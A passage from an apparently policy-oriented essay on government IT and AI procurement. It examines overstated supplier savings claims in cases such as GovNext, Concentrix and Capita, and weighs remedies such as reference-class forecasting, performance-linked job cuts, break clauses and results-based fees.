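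Publication and auditing do not force anyone to withdraw a false claim. GAO's report came out almost 18 months after the page first appeared, and GAO could only recommend that the page display its known flaws. DOGE did not respond to GAO's questions.

### Forecasts that start from past results

Catching a bad forecast is cheaper before signing the contract than after. In 2016 Western Australia's government chose suppliers for GovNext, a scheme under which its agencies would rent IT services instead of owning equipment. The business case projected savings of up to A$82.3 million a year, or A$68.4 million on more cautious assumptions, according to iTnews' *WA's GovNext IT buying scheme overstated savings*.

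Officials had based most of these estimates on the cheapest quote they received. When the state's auditor general recalculated them, the annual saving on cloud services fell from A$7 million to A$0.9 million, and the saving on networks from A$27 million to A$12 million, according to ZDNet's *Western Australian Auditor General exposes holes in GovNext business case*. None of the agencies the auditors had information on was paying prices as low as those in the business case, and some were paying about two and a half times as much.

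Computerworld's *WA's GovNext-ICT program to fall short on savings, audit finds* reported that the department responsible conceded there was "little doubt" the scheme would miss the A$65 million in savings it had promised over three years. GovNext did save some money, including an average of 22% for agencies that bought network services, against a forecast of at least 37%. An independent review earlier that year had called the business case strong, so departments cannot rely on an outside review to catch an unrealistic price.

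A department can base its forecast on similar completed projects instead of relying on one quote. Analysts work out what share of its promised saving each project achieved, then apply the typical share to the new proposal. They don't have to decide whether the proposal suffers from optimism bias, because the past results already reflect it.

Suppose the call centre's analysts find 20 comparable projects, and the median project achieved 60% of its promised gross saving. At that rate, the supplier's promised £10 million would become £6 million over five years. The system costs £7 million, so the department should expect to lose £1 million.

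It is hard to find 20 projects with reliable records of what they saved, and a single trial is a poor substitute. In HMRC's pilot for the tax credit contract, the supplier recommended changing 53% of the awards it investigated. Under the contract itself, Concentrix changed about 12%, though its mix of cases was different.

Projects from 2015 provide little evidence of what a 2026 model can do, so analysts could estimate the software's performance from a trial. They could use the old projects to estimate other factors, such as how long it takes to correct records or how many posts managers actually cut.

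### Cutting posts after the results are in

A department can also make job cuts depend on measured performance. It might agree to cut 20 of the call centre's 50 posts once the software has resolved 20% of queries for three months. A query would count as resolved only if the caller did not ring back within two weeks. The department would cut the remaining posts as the software reached higher targets. This works only if the finance ministry also waits before cutting the budget.

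Some governments test suppliers' claims even earlier. According to Procurement Magazine, Chile's digital agency has built a "sandbox", a separate test environment, where it checks suppliers' claims about their AI before deploying it fully.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions promises a similar safeguard for Synergy, the contract under which Capita will run payroll, personnel and finance services for more than 250,000 civil servants. The department says it will test the service before any transfer and keep the final decision on when to start, according to UK Parliament's *Capita* (2026). It also says its arrangements with the current supplier leave "no cliff edge". That would improve on the pension contract, where the Cabinet Office had no fallback when Capita was late.

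### A date for leaving

A break clause lets the buyer end a contract on a set date without proving that the supplier broke it. Without one, leaving can be slow or expensive. HMRC could have ended its contract with Concentrix by alleging a breach, which risked long litigation like Indiana's with IBM, or by giving three months' notice, which would probably have brought significant costs. It negotiated an early exit instead, and the £6.9 million was part of the price.

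In June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use a break clause to end an AI-related contract with Palantir in 2027, and either build a replacement or buy one from a British company, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). Palantir, an American data company, won the seven-year deal in 2023, reportedly worth £330 million, to supply the NHS with a platform for combining its data. The recommendation is not binding, and the committee made it because of dependence on a few foreign suppliers, not because of missing savings.

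To use a break clause against an unsupported savings claim, a department would need audited results before the break date. If the call centre's contract had a break after two years, auditors would have to measure the saving in the second year at the latest. The department would also need a workable alternative to the supplier. Lock-in makes the clause much less useful, because a supplier that knows the department cannot leave has little reason to fear the clause.

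### Does a supplier's record count?

A supplier might promise less if failure on one contract hurt its chances of winning the next. But the government chose Capita for Synergy in March 2026, while civil servants were still waiting for pensions that Capita should have paid.

The two awards show that a supplier's record may count for little. When Capita won the pension contract in 2023, officials considered past performance at the selection stage, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants*, and then evaluated the bids on quality, cost and social value. For Synergy, the department gave 70% of the marks to quality and 30% to cost. A 30% weight for cost can still decide a contest. If the cheapest bidder gets all 30 marks and a rival charging twice as much gets 15, the rival needs 15 more marks on quality to catch up.

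Even the price of Synergy is unclear. *Capita pledges pension-scheme 'lessons' for huge DWP contract* (Dunton, 2026) reports Capita's figure as £370 million over ten years, excluding "additional change and expansion services". An MP put it at £900 million in a November debate. Future contract variations may explain part of the gap. Sopra Steria, a rival bidder, has gone to court, alleging that Capita's bid was abnormally low.

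Andy McDonald, the Labour MP who opened that debate, left the bids to the courts but questioned whether the government should outsource such work at all, according to Hansard's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). He argued that departments could share modern technology without a contractor. A senior Cabinet Office official had said in June that outsourcing was the best value and that doing all the work in-house would have required more than 1,600 extra staff, Civil Service World's *Shared services* (2026) reported. HMRC and the Department for Transport share a similar service that the government runs itself, so auditors will eventually be able to compare it with the outsourced one.

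The official in charge of Synergy told MPs it was "a very different scenario" from the pension scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *Ministers refused to sign off £563m Capita contract*. A different division of Capita will do the work, and IBM, Oracle and Deloitte are providing the technology. The distinction is fair because missing automation was a large part of the pension failure. Clive Betts, one of the MPs, replied that Capita was still the same company with the same culture, and that officials had given similar assurances about pensions.

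Unnamed sources told Computer Weekly that ministers refused to approve a separate £563 million training contract for Capita because of the pension failures. If so, Capita's record affected the decision through a late political veto, not through the scoring. Suppliers cannot plan for such a veto, and it does not correct the forecasts in their bids.

A record of what each supplier promised and what auditors found it had delivered would be more useful. If a company's last three systems automated 60% of the work it had promised, a department could discount its next promise accordingly. New companies would have no record, so officials would have to judge them on trials. Suppliers would also dispute who was to blame for shortfalls. Capita points to the backlog it inherited, and Concentrix said that early problems contributed to later ones, according to City AM's *Concentrix £1bn tax credit outsourcing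 delivered savings of less than a fifth*.

### Higher bids, fewer bidders, slower adoption

Suppliers can reasonably object that they will charge more if they carry more risk. Suppose the call centre's supplier needs £7 million and sees a 40% chance that the saving will not appear, perhaps because managers fail to cut the posts. If its whole fee depends on the saving, it has to ask for £11.7 million to break even on average, which is more than the £10 million the system could save. If only a fifth of the fee is at risk, it needs to ask for £7.6 million. Compared with a fixed fee of £7 million, the department then pays £600,000 more if the saving appears and £900,000 less if it doesn't.

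This suggests making part of the supplier's fee depend on results it controls, such as how many queries its software resolves.

Strict terms may also put off bidders, especially small companies that cannot wait years to be paid. Only two companies bid for the civil service pension contract, so losing one would have ended the competition. But some of the companies that drop out may doubt their own forecasts, and having fewer bidders makes the winner's curse less severe.

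Officials worry about the cost of supervision and delay. HMRC had 120 people overseeing Concentrix in August 2015 and 42 by September 2016, when the service was collapsing. It had planned much of this reduction, because some of the 120 were there to train the contractor's staff or connect IT systems. A business case should deduct the cost of such a team from the projected saving.

Delay is a bigger drawback when the software works. Keeping the call centre's 50 staff for an extra six months costs £1 million, and the supplier may replace the model before a long trial ends. But if cutting the posts and then having the system fail would cost £4 million in temporary staff and compensation, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above one in four. Four of the six finished federal technology projects GAO checked were falling short of their savings targets. That is a small sample, and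 a missed target is less serious than a collapse in service, but a department would need good evidence to assume its own risk was much lower.
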